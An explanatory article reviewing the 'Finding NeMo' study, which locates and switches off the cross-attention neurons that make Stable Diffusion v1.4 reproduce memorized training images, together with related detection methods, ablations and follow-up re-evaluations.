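# The "Finding NeMo" study of memorization in diffusion models

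## What is memorization in an image generator, and what did the study set out to do?

An image generator has memorized a training image when it can reproduce all or a recognisable part of it. Developers train these programs on very large collections of images from the web, mostly without the consent of the people who made them, so a copy in the output can infringe a copyright or expose somebody's photograph. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the units inside Stable Diffusion v1.4, a popular generator, that cause the copying. They called their search method NeMo, short for "neuron memorization". They reported that a few units, sometimes only one, account for a given copied image, and that switching those units off stops the copying.

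Five researchers wrote the study and presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Dominik Hintersdorf and Lukas Struppek, who contributed equally, worked at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Kristian Kersting worked at both institutions and was also affiliated with the Hessian Center for AI (hessian.AI). Adam Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch were at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security.

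### How noise and a prompt become an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is at bottom a program for removing noise. In training, the developer takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The time step $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. At small $t$ the image is almost clean, and at the last step $T$ almost nothing of it is left. Training teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise by reducing the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\|^2$. A separate text encoder converts the caption into the text embedding $y$, which has one vector (a list of numbers) for each "token", a word or piece of a word.

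To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and runs the process backwards, from $t=T$ down to 1:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the noise setting for a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of those settings up to step $t$. Each pass removes part of the predicted noise. Hintersdorf and colleagues used 50 passes per picture. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a new seed normally gives a different image. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, then decodes the result into pixels.

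The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net. Its down-blocks condense the picture into a coarser representation, a mid-block works on that, and its up-blocks restore the detail. The text enters through cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion has sixteen: the down-blocks hold six, the up-blocks nine, and the mid-block a single one. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned matrices to get three sets of vectors: queries $Q=z_tW_Q$ from the half-finished picture $z_t$, and keys $K=yW_K$ and values $V=yW_V$ from the text embedding. It combines them as

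$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is a scaling factor. The product $QK^T$ compares every region of the picture with every token of the prompt. The softmax function turns those comparisons into weights that add up to one for each region, and the region then receives a weighted mix of the tokens' value vectors. Keys and queries thus settle how much a region takes from each token, while the values are the content it takes.

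The study concentrated on the value layers because of these different roles. Queries come from the picture and carry the prompt only indirectly. Keys come straight from the text, but they pass through the softmax, where the effect of any one number depends on all the others, so removing one may change very little. Values do not pass through the softmax, so setting one output coordinate of a value layer to zero closes one channel from the text to the image and leaves the layer's other channels unchanged. In the study, a "neuron" is one such coordinate. In most text-to-image models, cross-attention is also the only route by which the prompt reaches the noise predictor.

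### Whole copies and partial copies

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a memorized prompt leads to the same picture from any random starting noise.

Researchers call it verbatim memorization when a generated image matches a training image almost pixel for pixel. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a portrait in Stable Diffusion's training set captioned "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The model generates a nearly identical portrait from the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz".

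Template memorization is looser than verbatim memorization. The model reproduces part of a training image or its layout, but the details vary. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, noticed it in pictures from online shops, which often reuse one scene and change a single element. For example, captions for the carpet brand Shaw Floors make the model generate the shop's picture with a carpet of a different colour.

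Nasr and colleagues had shown earlier in 2023 that an outsider could systematically extract training images from Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images, generated 500 pictures from each (175 million in all) and flagged a caption when at least ten of its pictures were nearly identical. They extracted 94 training images by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they included copies identified by eye. The strict count is about one caption in 3,700, even though the search favoured duplicated images, which models memorize far more readily than images that occur once. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and 35% were under an explicit copyright notice that does not permit free reuse.

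Webster found a test that takes much less computation. A caption that triggers a copy tends to yield a clear picture after a single denoising step, while an ordinary caption yields a blur. Webster used this to score the captions of two million heavily duplicated images from LAION, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion. Wen and colleagues then evaluated their detection method on 500 memorized captions found with Webster's tool, and this list became the usual test set, which Hintersdorf and colleagues also used.

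### Sorting the 500 captions

Most of this research measures copying with the SSCD score. A neural network built for copy detection turns each of two images into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The score is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for unrelated images. By convention, a score above 0.7 counts as a copy.

To divide the test set at that threshold, Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per caption and compared each with the caption's training image. They labelled the caption verbatim if any of the ten scored above 0.7, and template otherwise. They sorted 16 captions by hand because the original images were no longer available. The follow-up study, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025), reports 112 verbatim and 388 template cases.

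The template group is therefore a mixed set of leftover captions. Wen and colleagues describe all 500 captions as scoring above 0.7, but this cannot be true for the paired training images, because Hintersdorf and colleagues measured a median score of 0.04 for the template captions. Part of the gap may come from captions that produce an exact copy of a training image paired with a different caption. Webster recorded these cases separately, but comparing outputs only with each caption's own paired image misses them. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that template memorization has no rigorous definition, so a common background pattern and a copied artwork get the same label. They also found that one caption can lead to many different training images, as many as 17 in 20 generations.

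Stable Diffusion v1.4 dates from 2022, and later generators seem to copy less, though the evidence is thin. Their developers removed many duplicates from the training data, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests only template copying on Stable Diffusion v2.0 because verbatim copies have become much rarer. Di and colleagues ran the 500 old captions through Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little memorization, but they warned that the captions it has memorized may be different ones. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) used short product phrases such as "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" and got template copies from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though to a lesser extent than from older models. By contrast, *MMDT* (2025), a broad test of trustworthiness, rates later Stable Diffusion versions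 as worse for memorization, with v2 the worst. It also finds memorization of concepts stronger than memorization of pixels, so its ranking may be a poor guide to exact copying. Kowalczuk and colleagues note that v1.4 remains the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized captions. For the newer SDXL, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) first had to induce memorization by fine-tuning the model on 51 of Webster's caption and image pairs. None of these tests covers a generator released after 2024.

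### The defences of 2024

The crudest defence is to block words in prompts. Midjourney banned "Afghan" to keep its generator from imitating the famous photograph of the Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model can still recreate it.

Developers can also remove duplicates before training, which greatly reduces verbatim copying. Webster extracted 71 verbatim copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion and 4 from the second, whose developers had deduplicated the data. Template copies fell only from 45 to 21. Deduplication misses shop pictures that differ only in the colour of the carpet.

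Other defences act while the model generates. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) add random tokens to the prompt, which shifts the text embedding away from the one that triggers the copy. Wen and colleagues shift it deliberately. At each step Stable Diffusion makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt's embedding $y$ and one with the embedding $y_\varnothing$ of an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between them:

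$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y_\varnothing)$$

The size of this difference measures how strongly the text influences the image, and it is unusually large for memorized prompts. Wen and colleagues therefore adjust the embedding by gradient descent at the first step until the difference falls to a chosen target, which takes at most six seconds on their hardware. For training, they propose leaving out any sample whose difference exceeds a threshold, which adds about 10% to training time.

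Ren and colleagues (2024) rescale the logits in the attention formula, the numbers that go into the softmax. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that cross-attention layers tend to overfit to the embeddings of certain tokens, so changing how much weight those tokens get could reduce copying. On the 500 captions, the better of these generation-time methods suppress copying about as well as NeMo does.

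### Why look for neurons?

Hintersdorf and colleagues had a different complaint about them. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can keep a safeguard switched on. The weights of Stable Diffusion are public, however, and anyone who downloads them can run the plain model and leave the safeguard out. Cleaning the data and training again would change the weights themselves, but Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training even one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars. The aim of *Finding NeMo* was a repair that a developer could make once, to an existing model, before releasing it: find the neurons behind a memorized image and set their output to zero for good. (The follow-up study later tested whether this removes the image or merely hides it.)

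Such a repair assumes that memorization can be located in the network. Maini and colleagues (2023) had already looked for it in image classifiers by switching off units, meaning single neurons or convolutional channels, until the classifier changed its label for a memorized training image. The units responsible were spread throughout the network, whereas earlier work had placed memorization in the deeper layers. Their method does not carry over to diffusion models, which assign no labels. Hintersdorf and colleagues needed another sign that the copying had stopped, and it had to be quick enough to compute after every change to the set of switched-off neurons.

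## How does NeMo find the neurons behind a copied image?

NeMo works on one caption at a time, and the developer must already know that the caption triggers a copy. It first switches off a broad set of candidate neurons, enough to stop the copying. It then switches them back on to find out which ones contributed to the copying.

### The memorization score

Because a memorized prompt gives much the same picture from any seed, NeMo could check for copying by comparing finished pictures, at 50 denoising passes each. Hintersdorf and colleagues compare only the first pass. For each of ten seeds they subtract the starting noise from the first noise prediction:

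$$\delta^{(i)} = \epsilon_\theta(x_T^{(i)},T,y) - x_T^{(i)}$$

They rescale each difference so that its values run from 0 to 1. Then they compare the differences in pairs by the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look:

$$\text{SSIM}(\delta,\delta') = \frac{2mm'+C_1}{m^2+m'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2c+C_2}{v+v'+C_2}$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the mean pixel values of the two differences, $v$ and $v'$ are their variances, and $c$ is their covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. Two identical images score 1. The highest value among the pairs is the prompt's memorization score.

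Hintersdorf and colleagues scored 50,000 ordinary LAION captions as a baseline. The mean was 0.358 and the standard deviation 0.070. They set the threshold $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ at the sum of the two, 0.428, and treat a prompt as no longer memorized once its score falls below that.

Why should one step be enough? Hintersdorf and colleagues argued from intuition and from pictures: for memorized prompts, the differences already resemble the final image, while for ordinary prompts they have no clear structure. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, supplied the algebra. Every noise prediction implies a guess $\hat{x}$ at the finished picture. Written in terms of that guess, the difference is

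$$\epsilon_\theta(x_T,T,y) - x_T = \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}}-1\right)x_T - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_T}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}\;\hat{x}$$

The first term is what remains of the starting noise, which changes with the seed. This term is tiny because $\bar\alpha_T$ is close to zero at the first step. With $\bar\alpha_T = 0.005$, for example, the starting noise has a weight of 0.0025 and the guessed picture a weight of 0.07. The difference is therefore mostly a faint negative of the guessed picture, and if the network guesses the same training image from every seed, the ten differences look alike. Kim and colleagues also found that, in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the guesses start out closer to the training image for memorized captions than for others.

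The algebra explains less about ordinary prompts. An ideal network given almost pure noise would guess an average of the pictures that fit the caption, and this average would hardly depend on the seed either. Ordinary prompts score lower in practice, but this is an empirical finding. Work on a different signal supports early detection in general. In *JaRS*, Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026) measure how the denoised picture reacts to small changes in the noisy input, and identify memorized prompts after 5 of 50 steps.

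The score can also be used to detect memorized prompts. It reached an AUROC of 98%, meaning that it ranks a random memorized prompt above a random ordinary one 98% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 87.6% of the memorized prompts. For verbatim cases alone, the AUROC was 99.64% and the detection rate was 98.21%. The detector of Wen and colleagues, which measures how much the text influences the noise prediction, reached an AUROC of 96.0% at the first step with one seed and 99.0% with four, though against a different set of ordinary prompts. Later detectors need even less computation. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) compares several that require no denoising.

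Hintersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their score, which the later steps of the method rely on, cannot always separate the copied part of a template image from the rest.

### Choosing the candidates

The next step is to look for neurons that behave oddly on the memorized prompt. A value layer computes its output from the text embedding alone, so a neuron's activation is the same for every seed and every denoising step, and NeMo has to read it only once. It averages the absolute activation over the tokens of the prompt to get a single number $a$ for each neuron. It then compares this with the same neuron's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on ordinary prompts:

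$$z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

In the first round, NeMo switches off every neuron whose z-score exceeds 5 and recomputes the memorization score. If the score is still above 0.428, NeMo lowers the cutoff by 0.25 and repeats the test with the larger set of neurons.

Some neurons vary so much on ordinary prompts that even a very high activation gives them a modest z-score. To catch these, NeMo also adds the $k$ neurons with the highest activations in each layer. It starts with $k=0$ and raises $k$ by one each round.

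The rounds end when the score drops below the threshold or the cutoff reaches a preset minimum. If the cutoff reaches its minimum first, the prompt still counts as memorized, and NeMo uses the score it has reached as a new, looser threshold in the next stage.

### Switching candidates back on

Many candidates play no part in the memorization. To remove them quickly, NeMo takes one layer at a time and switches all its candidates back on while keeping those in the other layers off. If the score stays below the threshold, that layer's candidates were not needed, and NeMo drops them all. It then tests the remaining neurons one by one in the same way. The neurons left at the end are the memorization neurons.

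An example with invented numbers shows the whole procedure. A toy network has two value layers, with neurons A, B and C in the first and neuron D in the second.

| Neuron | Normal mean | Standard deviation | Activation on this prompt | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 4.8 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 4.9 |

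| Step | Neurons off | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff 5, $k=0$ | A | 0.71 | Still copying, so go on |
| Cutoff 4.75, $k=1$ | A, B, C, D | 0.31 | Copying has stopped |
| Switch layer 1 back on | D | 0.85 | Keep A, B and C for now |
| Switch layer 2 back on | A, B, C | 0.33 | Drop D |
| Switch A back on | B, C | 0.66 | Keep A |
| Switch B back on | A, C | 0.35 | Drop B |
| Switch C back on | A | 0.71 | Keep C |

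NeMo ends with neurons A and C. It added C only because C had the highest activation in its layer. If NeMo had used z-scores alone, it would not have added C until the cutoff fell to 1.75, and in a real network it would have added many harmless neurons first.

The result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose that switching off either of two neurons is enough to stop a copy. When NeMo switches the first one back on, the second is still off, so the score stays low and NeMo drops the first and keeps the second. If it had started with the second, it would have kept the first instead. The final set may therefore not be the only one that lowers the score when switched off.

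For prompts that reach the minimum cutoff, the looser threshold equals the score with all candidates off, so NeMo keeps a neuron even if the score rises only slightly. This may be one reason it returns more than 100 neurons for some prompts, most of them template cases. Hintersdorf and colleagues attribute these high counts to memorization of the images being spread over many neurons in several layers. They also report that switching off all the neurons found does not fully stop the copying in these cases, which they call rare.

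### Two versions of the score

The description so far follows the paper's main text, in which Hintersdorf and colleagues compare seeds with one another. Their pseudocode in the appendix instead compares the noise differences from the intact model with those from the model after the switch-off. It applies the same threshold of 0.428, although they derived that number from comparisons between seeds.

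In the main text's version, which compares seeds, a low score means the picture varies with the seed again. In the pseudocode's version, which compares "before" and "after", a low score means the first step has moved away from the original copy. Usually both should happen together, but if switching off a neuron replaced one fixed picture with another, the model would pass the pseudocode's test and fail the main text's.

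The main text and the pseudocode also differ, in a smaller way, on how to select candidate neurons. The main text uses the absolute value of the z-score, which also admits neurons with unusually low activation, while the pseudocode admits only those with unusually high activation. This probably matters little, since deactivating a neuron whose activation is already low changes little. Anyone repeating the study should check the published code on both points.

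### Why only seven layers?

NeMo searches only the cross-attention value layers in the down-blocks and the mid-block. It doesn't search the value layers in the up-blocks or any key layers.

Hintersdorf and colleagues based this choice partly on a test with 100 memorized prompts. They set the entire output of one key or value layer at a time to zero, generated ten images per prompt, and compared these with the training image by SSCD score. Among the value layers, the first down-block layer and the mid-block layer had the largest effect, while the up-block layers had hardly any. Removing certain key layers, especially the fourth and sixth, also lowered the SSCD score, but often because the image no longer matched the prompt or lost quality.

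This is reasonable evidence for starting with the value layers, but weaker evidence for stopping at the mid-block, because removing one layer at a time cannot reveal layers that compensate for each other. Hintersdorf and colleagues kept the other down-block layers, whose individual effects were small, because they expected layers to act in combination. The up-block layers could also act in combination. The test is also more informative for verbatim copies, because template images have SSCD scores close to zero even with no layers removed.

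NeMo may find no neurons in a layer even if the layer as a whole has a large effect. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo on the verbatim images, it selected no neurons in layers 2, 6 and 7 (the mid-block layer).

The evidence for ruling out the convolutional layers is weaker. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off a random half of the neurons in each convolutional layer of the down-blocks. The model either kept copying the image, or the image quality deteriorated and sometimes collapsed. But switching off random neurons is a poor way to test whether a small group of neurons causes the copying. When they switched off a few random neurons in the value layers as a control, the copying also continued, even though NeMo finds neurons there that do affect copying. A fair test would select convolutional neurons by their behaviour on the memorized prompt, as NeMo does in the value layers.

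Hintersdorf and colleagues also reported no sign of memorization in the fully connected layers. However, Kowalczuk and colleagues used Wanda, a rival pruning method, to remove selected weights in such layers, and this stopped the original captions from producing copied images.

In the paper, Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. On their conference poster, they are less careful and state that all memorization is confined to value layers in the down-blocks, a claim too broad for their experiments to support.

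### What each part contributes

Hintersdorf and colleagues repeated the search with parts of it removed or settings changed. The last two columns of the table give the SSCD similarity between images made before and after switching off the neurons, so a high value means much of the copy remains. All figures are medians.

| Setting | Neurons, verbatim | Neurons, template | Similarity, verbatim | Similarity, template |
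|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (threshold 0.428) | 4 | 21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No refinement | 26.5 | 674.5 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| No top-k neurons | 11 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Threshold 0.288 | 10.5 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.358 | 6 | 30 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Threshold 0.498 | 3 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| With classifier-free guidance | 3 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Switching off the candidate neurons already stops the copying, and refinement adds little to that effect. Refinement is useful because it shrinks the set, by a factor of more than 30 for template prompts. Without the top-k rule, NeMo finds more neurons, and switching them off is less effective at stopping the copying, especially for template prompts.

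The threshold hardly affects how well switching off the neurons works, but it strongly affects how many neurons NeMo finds. From the lowest setting to the highest, the median for template prompts falls from 32 neurons to 7. Using classifier-free guidance, the amplified difference between predictions with and without the prompt, during the search cuts the median from 21 to 6 but doubles the number of passes through the network. The number of neurons said to memorize an image therefore depends partly on NeMo's settings. Verbatim copies need fewer neurons than template copies in every row.

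To check for false positives, Hintersdorf and colleagues ran NeMo on 500 fresh captions that the model had not memorized. It returned no neurons for 442 of them and a median of 62 neurons for the other 58, more than for a typical memorized prompt. Some false positives can be expected because the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean. They are a reason to confirm that a caption is memorized before pruning any neurons.

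The standard settings may also need adjusting for another model. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that these settings did not stop the copying on Stable Diffusion v2.0. They had to set the minimum cutoff at 0.25 and lower the cutoff in steps of 0.2, which made NeMo prune more neurons.

On data-centre graphics cards, the search takes about 15 seconds on average for a verbatim prompt and 45 for a template prompt, or roughly five and a half hours for all 500 captions. Refinement takes up more than four fifths of that time because it needs a new score for every neuron it tests. NeMo uses little memory because it computes no gradients. Once a developer has removed the neurons, generating an image takes no extra computation.

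## What happens when those neurons are switched off?

For each of the 500 memorized captions, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off the neurons NeMo had found for that caption and generated ten images. They used different seeds from those in the search, so the test would not favour neurons that only suited one set of starting noise. They used SSCD scores to compare the new images with the training image, with the intact model's images and with one another. They also measured prompt alignment with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text.

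For verbatim captions, switching off a median of four neurons reduced the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. The similarity between images from different seeds fell from 0.99 to 0.16, so the same caption produced varied pictures again. Prompt alignment barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.31, so the new pictures still roughly matched the caption.

To check whether any damage to these layers would stop the copying, Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in them, and repeated this five times. The median similarity stayed at 0.80, so the effect depends on which neurons are switched off.

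The evidence for template captions is weaker. Images generated from these captions copy only part of a training image, and SSCD compares whole pictures, so their median similarity to the training image was low both before the switch-off (0.04) and after it (0.05). Hintersdorf and colleagues relied instead on the similarity between images made before and after, which was 0.05. This shows that the pictures changed a great deal, but not that the copied part is gone, since the original template images also scored close to zero against the training images they partly copied.

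### Comparison with earlier defences

Hintersdorf and colleagues ran the same test on three defences that act during generation: adjusting the prompt embedding (Wen and colleagues), scaling attention (Ren and colleagues), and adding random tokens (Somepalli and colleagues). All figures are medians.

| Defence | Similarity to training image, verbatim | Similarity before and after, template | Prompt alignment, verbatim |
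|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Random neurons off | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| NeMo | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Prompt-embedding adjustment | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Attention scaling | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 random token | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 random tokens | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

On verbatim captions, NeMo works about as well as the better defences, though prompt-embedding adjustment, attention scaling and adding ten random tokens all reach slightly lower similarity scores. Adding one random token works for some captions and fails for others, with scores that vary widely around a median of 0.59. Adding ten stops the copying but makes the image match the prompt less closely.

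The case for NeMo is therefore that it is permanent and adds no work during generation. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) gives an idea of the drawbacks that generation-time defences can have. It compares seven methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including its own, and the slowest took about five times as long as the fastest. In its sample pictures, some rival methods add objects not in the prompt, some lower the image quality, and some hardly reduce the copying. These pictures are there to promote the paper's own method, so they are only mild evidence against the others.

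### The copies that remain

Kowalczuk and colleagues later repeated the test with the original captions, counting an image as memorized if at least one of ten generations scored above 0.7. By that standard, the intact model reproduced 98% of the verbatim images. With NeMo's neurons switched off, it still reproduced 20%, or about 22 of the 112. After pruning with Wanda, the rival method, it reproduced none.

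A low median score is compatible with a 20% memorization rate. If a caption yields nine unrelated pictures that score 0.05 and one copy that scores 0.85, the median is 0.05, but the image counts as memorized because one copy is enough. A median across captions also hides the worst cases, since it would stay the same if the captions above it all produced perfect copies. The memorization rate is more useful to somebody whose photograph is in the training data, because a user can generate ten pictures and keep the copy.

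The follow-up also reports a higher typical similarity after NeMo, 0.33 instead of 0.09. Part of this gap probably comes from how the two studies combine the ten images. The follow-up's scores are also higher for the intact model (0.90 instead of 0.83 for verbatim captions, and 0.17 instead of 0.04 for template ones), which would be expected if it used the best match for each caption. Images generated from ordinary captions scored 0.17 against those captions' training images, which is a fairer baseline than zero. Wanda's score of 0.20 is close to that baseline, while NeMo's 0.33 is noticeably above it.

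For template captions, Kowalczuk and colleagues found a similarity of 0.54 between images made before and after NeMo, where the original study found 0.05. Choosing the best match may again explain some of the difference, but Wanda scored only 0.18 on the same measure, so NeMo seems to have left many template images largely unchanged. The follow-up's memorization rates for this group are hard to use because one table gives the rate after NeMo as 15% and another as 6%. The first table also lists 100% for the intact model, which cannot be right under the 0.7 rule, since Hintersdorf and colleagues defined the template group largely by scores below 0.7.

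### How many neurons does a copy need?

Switching off a single neuron was enough for 28 verbatim captions, a quarter of the group. Five or fewer were enough for two thirds of the verbatim captions and about 30% of the template ones, while about a third of the template captions involved 50 neurons or more. When Di and colleagues ran NeMo on the same 500 captions, the number of neurons it found ranged from 0 to 436, so for some memorized captions there were no neurons to switch off.

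Most of the neurons responsible for verbatim copies are in the first value layers of the down-blocks, while deeper layers play a larger part in template copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that template copies involve more neurons because their pictures vary more, but they did not test this.

Several captions share the same neurons. Neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer together account for 17% of the verbatim captions (about 19). Neuron 25 is involved in copying pictures of people. The main text links neuron 221 to podcast covers, but a figure caption in the appendix links it to people. That figure caption may be a mistake, since it is almost identical to the one for neuron 25. In the third value layer, neurons 507 and 517 are involved in template copies of iPhone cases.

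This sharing suggests that each neuron is part of a signal that sets off the copying, and that the picture itself comes from elsewhere in the network. A neuron in a value layer supplies only one number for each token of the prompt, which is far too little to hold a photograph, let alone several portraits. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly describe the neurons as triggers, although they also write of images "memorized by a single neuron".

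Their test of weaker interventions points in the same direction. Instead of setting the neurons' outputs to zero, they multiplied them by a factor.

| Factor | Similarity to training image, verbatim | Similarity before and after, template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0 (switched off) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

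With the neurons at three quarters of their normal strength, the model still produces nearly the same copies, and at half strength much of the similarity remains. Most of the drop comes between half and quarter strength. One would expect a steadier decline if the picture's content passed through these neurons in proportion to their output. Reversing the sign of their output has no clear advantage over setting it to zero.

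### Foreground and background

To catch partial copies, Di and colleagues built a measure that scores the foreground and the background separately. It works in three steps:

1. A segmentation program divides the generated image and the training image into foreground and background.
2. The measure computes three similarities: between the whole images, between the foregrounds and between the backgrounds.
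3. If the whole images are similar enough, the result is verbatim memorization. If not, the measure checks the foregrounds and then the backgrounds, and records the first match. If nothing matches, it classes the image as not memorized.

They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares two pictures at several resolutions. They generated five images for each of the 500 captions and compared every image with the 498 training images they could still retrieve, making about 1.2 million comparisons. Unlike the earlier tests, this also catches copies of a training image that belongs to another caption.

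Most of the tested methods, which all change the model's weights or neurons, removed more than 90% of the verbatim copies. Background copying also fell sharply. Foreground copying persisted, and it is usually more harmful because a copied character or artwork matters more than a copied colour scheme. Single captions also still produced matches with several different training images.

The exact extent of this is open to doubt. Di and colleagues had labelled 1,500 images by hand to choose their similarity score. On whole images, MS-SSIM was better than SSCD at telling verbatim from template copies, but worse at the distinction that matters here, between template copies and images with no copying (an AUROC of 0.962 against 0.992). The measure also blanks out everything except the foregrounds before comparing them, and blank areas match perfectly. It has a special rule for foregrounds that fill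 less than 3% of the picture, but a foreground that fills a tenth still leaves most of both pictures blank, which could inflate the score.

Kowalczuk and colleagues adapted the measure to use SSCD and got a different result. In the intact model, 14% of the template captions produced a foreground copy and 9% a background copy. After NeMo, both figures were zero. These results also leave it unclear how much foreground copying survives NeMo. The same table gives two memorization rates for whole images after NeMo, 6% and 0%, although the two columns agree for the intact model and for every other defence when the original captions are used. The measure also finds a copied foreground for only 14% of captions known to cause partial copying, so it must miss much of that copying.

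The two re-measurements are not fully independent of the original study. All five of its authors worked on the follow-up, and Dziedzic and Boenisch also co-wrote the foreground-background paper.

### Pooling neurons across similar captions

One caption can make the model reproduce many training images, and similar captions produce overlapping sets, so Di and colleagues argued that memorization is a property of groups of captions. Their variant of the method, NeMo-C, converts the 500 captions into CLIP embeddings and sorts them into 12 clusters, one of which consists of captions for Shaw Floors carpets. It then runs the normal search on each caption and combines the results by cluster, so that every caption is tested with all the neurons found for its cluster switched off.

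To compare methods, they gave each image points according to how its class changed:

| Before | Not memorized after | Background copy after | Foreground copy after | Verbatim copy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | +2.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | no change |
| Foreground copy | +1.5 | +1.0 | no change | −0.5 |
| Background copy | +0.5 | no change | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Not memorized | no change | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

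Averaged over 2,500 images, NeMo-C scored 0.83, Wanda 0.79, NeMo 0.74, and a model fine-tuned by the method of Wen and colleagues 0.67. NeMo-C's improvement over NeMo makes sense if related captions share neurons, because a search on one caption may miss a neuron that a search on a related caption finds.

The differences are small, however, and Di and colleagues report no margin of error. The weights are also a matter of judgement. An image that goes from a foreground copy to a background copy gains 1.0 point, while one that goes the other way loses only 0.5. Different weights could change the order of NeMo-C and Wanda. With NeMo-C, the model also still produces a verbatim copy in some cases.

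### Does the model still make good pictures?

A developer who wants to release a repaired model must switch off the neurons for all known captions at once. The copying results above come from models with only one caption's neurons switched off, or one cluster's for NeMo-C, so they don't show how much quality the released model would lose.

In a separate test of image quality, Hintersdorf and colleagues ranked the memorization neurons by how often NeMo had found them, switched off more and more of them, and generated pictures from ordinary captions in COCO, a standard image collection. They scored the results with FID and a related measure, KID, which both compare the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. Neither score changed much with up to 750 neurons off, and switching off random neurons gave similar results. In another test, they switched off up to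 150 neurons and compared the outputs of the attention layers before and after on 500 ordinary captions. The similarity stayed at 0.98 or higher. They concluded that a developer can prune the memorization neurons without compromising image quality.

In a follow-up study, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that FID worsened from 14.44 to 15.16, or 5%, when they switched off all the neurons that NeMo had found for verbatim captions. With all the neurons for template captions off, it worsened to 18.97, or 31%. But KID stayed at 0.0061 in the verbatim case and improved to 0.0048 in the template case. Kowalczuk and colleagues also describe the procedure inconsistently, later writing that they switched off only the 500 most frequent neurons. If that is right, the rise in FID to 18.97 is difficult to reconcile with the flat curve up to 750 neurons in the original study.

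Other measures in the follow-up suggest a modest loss. PickScore and HPSv3, two programs trained to predict which pictures people prefer, ranked five versions of the model from best to worst. The averages, where lower is better, were:

| Version | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| NeMo | 2.97 | 3.07 |
| Wanda | 3.49 | 3.55 |

With the neurons NeMo identified switched off, the model scored lower than the intact model in seven of eight categories on a benchmark of how well images follow detailed prompts, and tied in the eighth. The largest relative drop, from 0.123 to 0.102, was in placing objects correctly in relation to each other.

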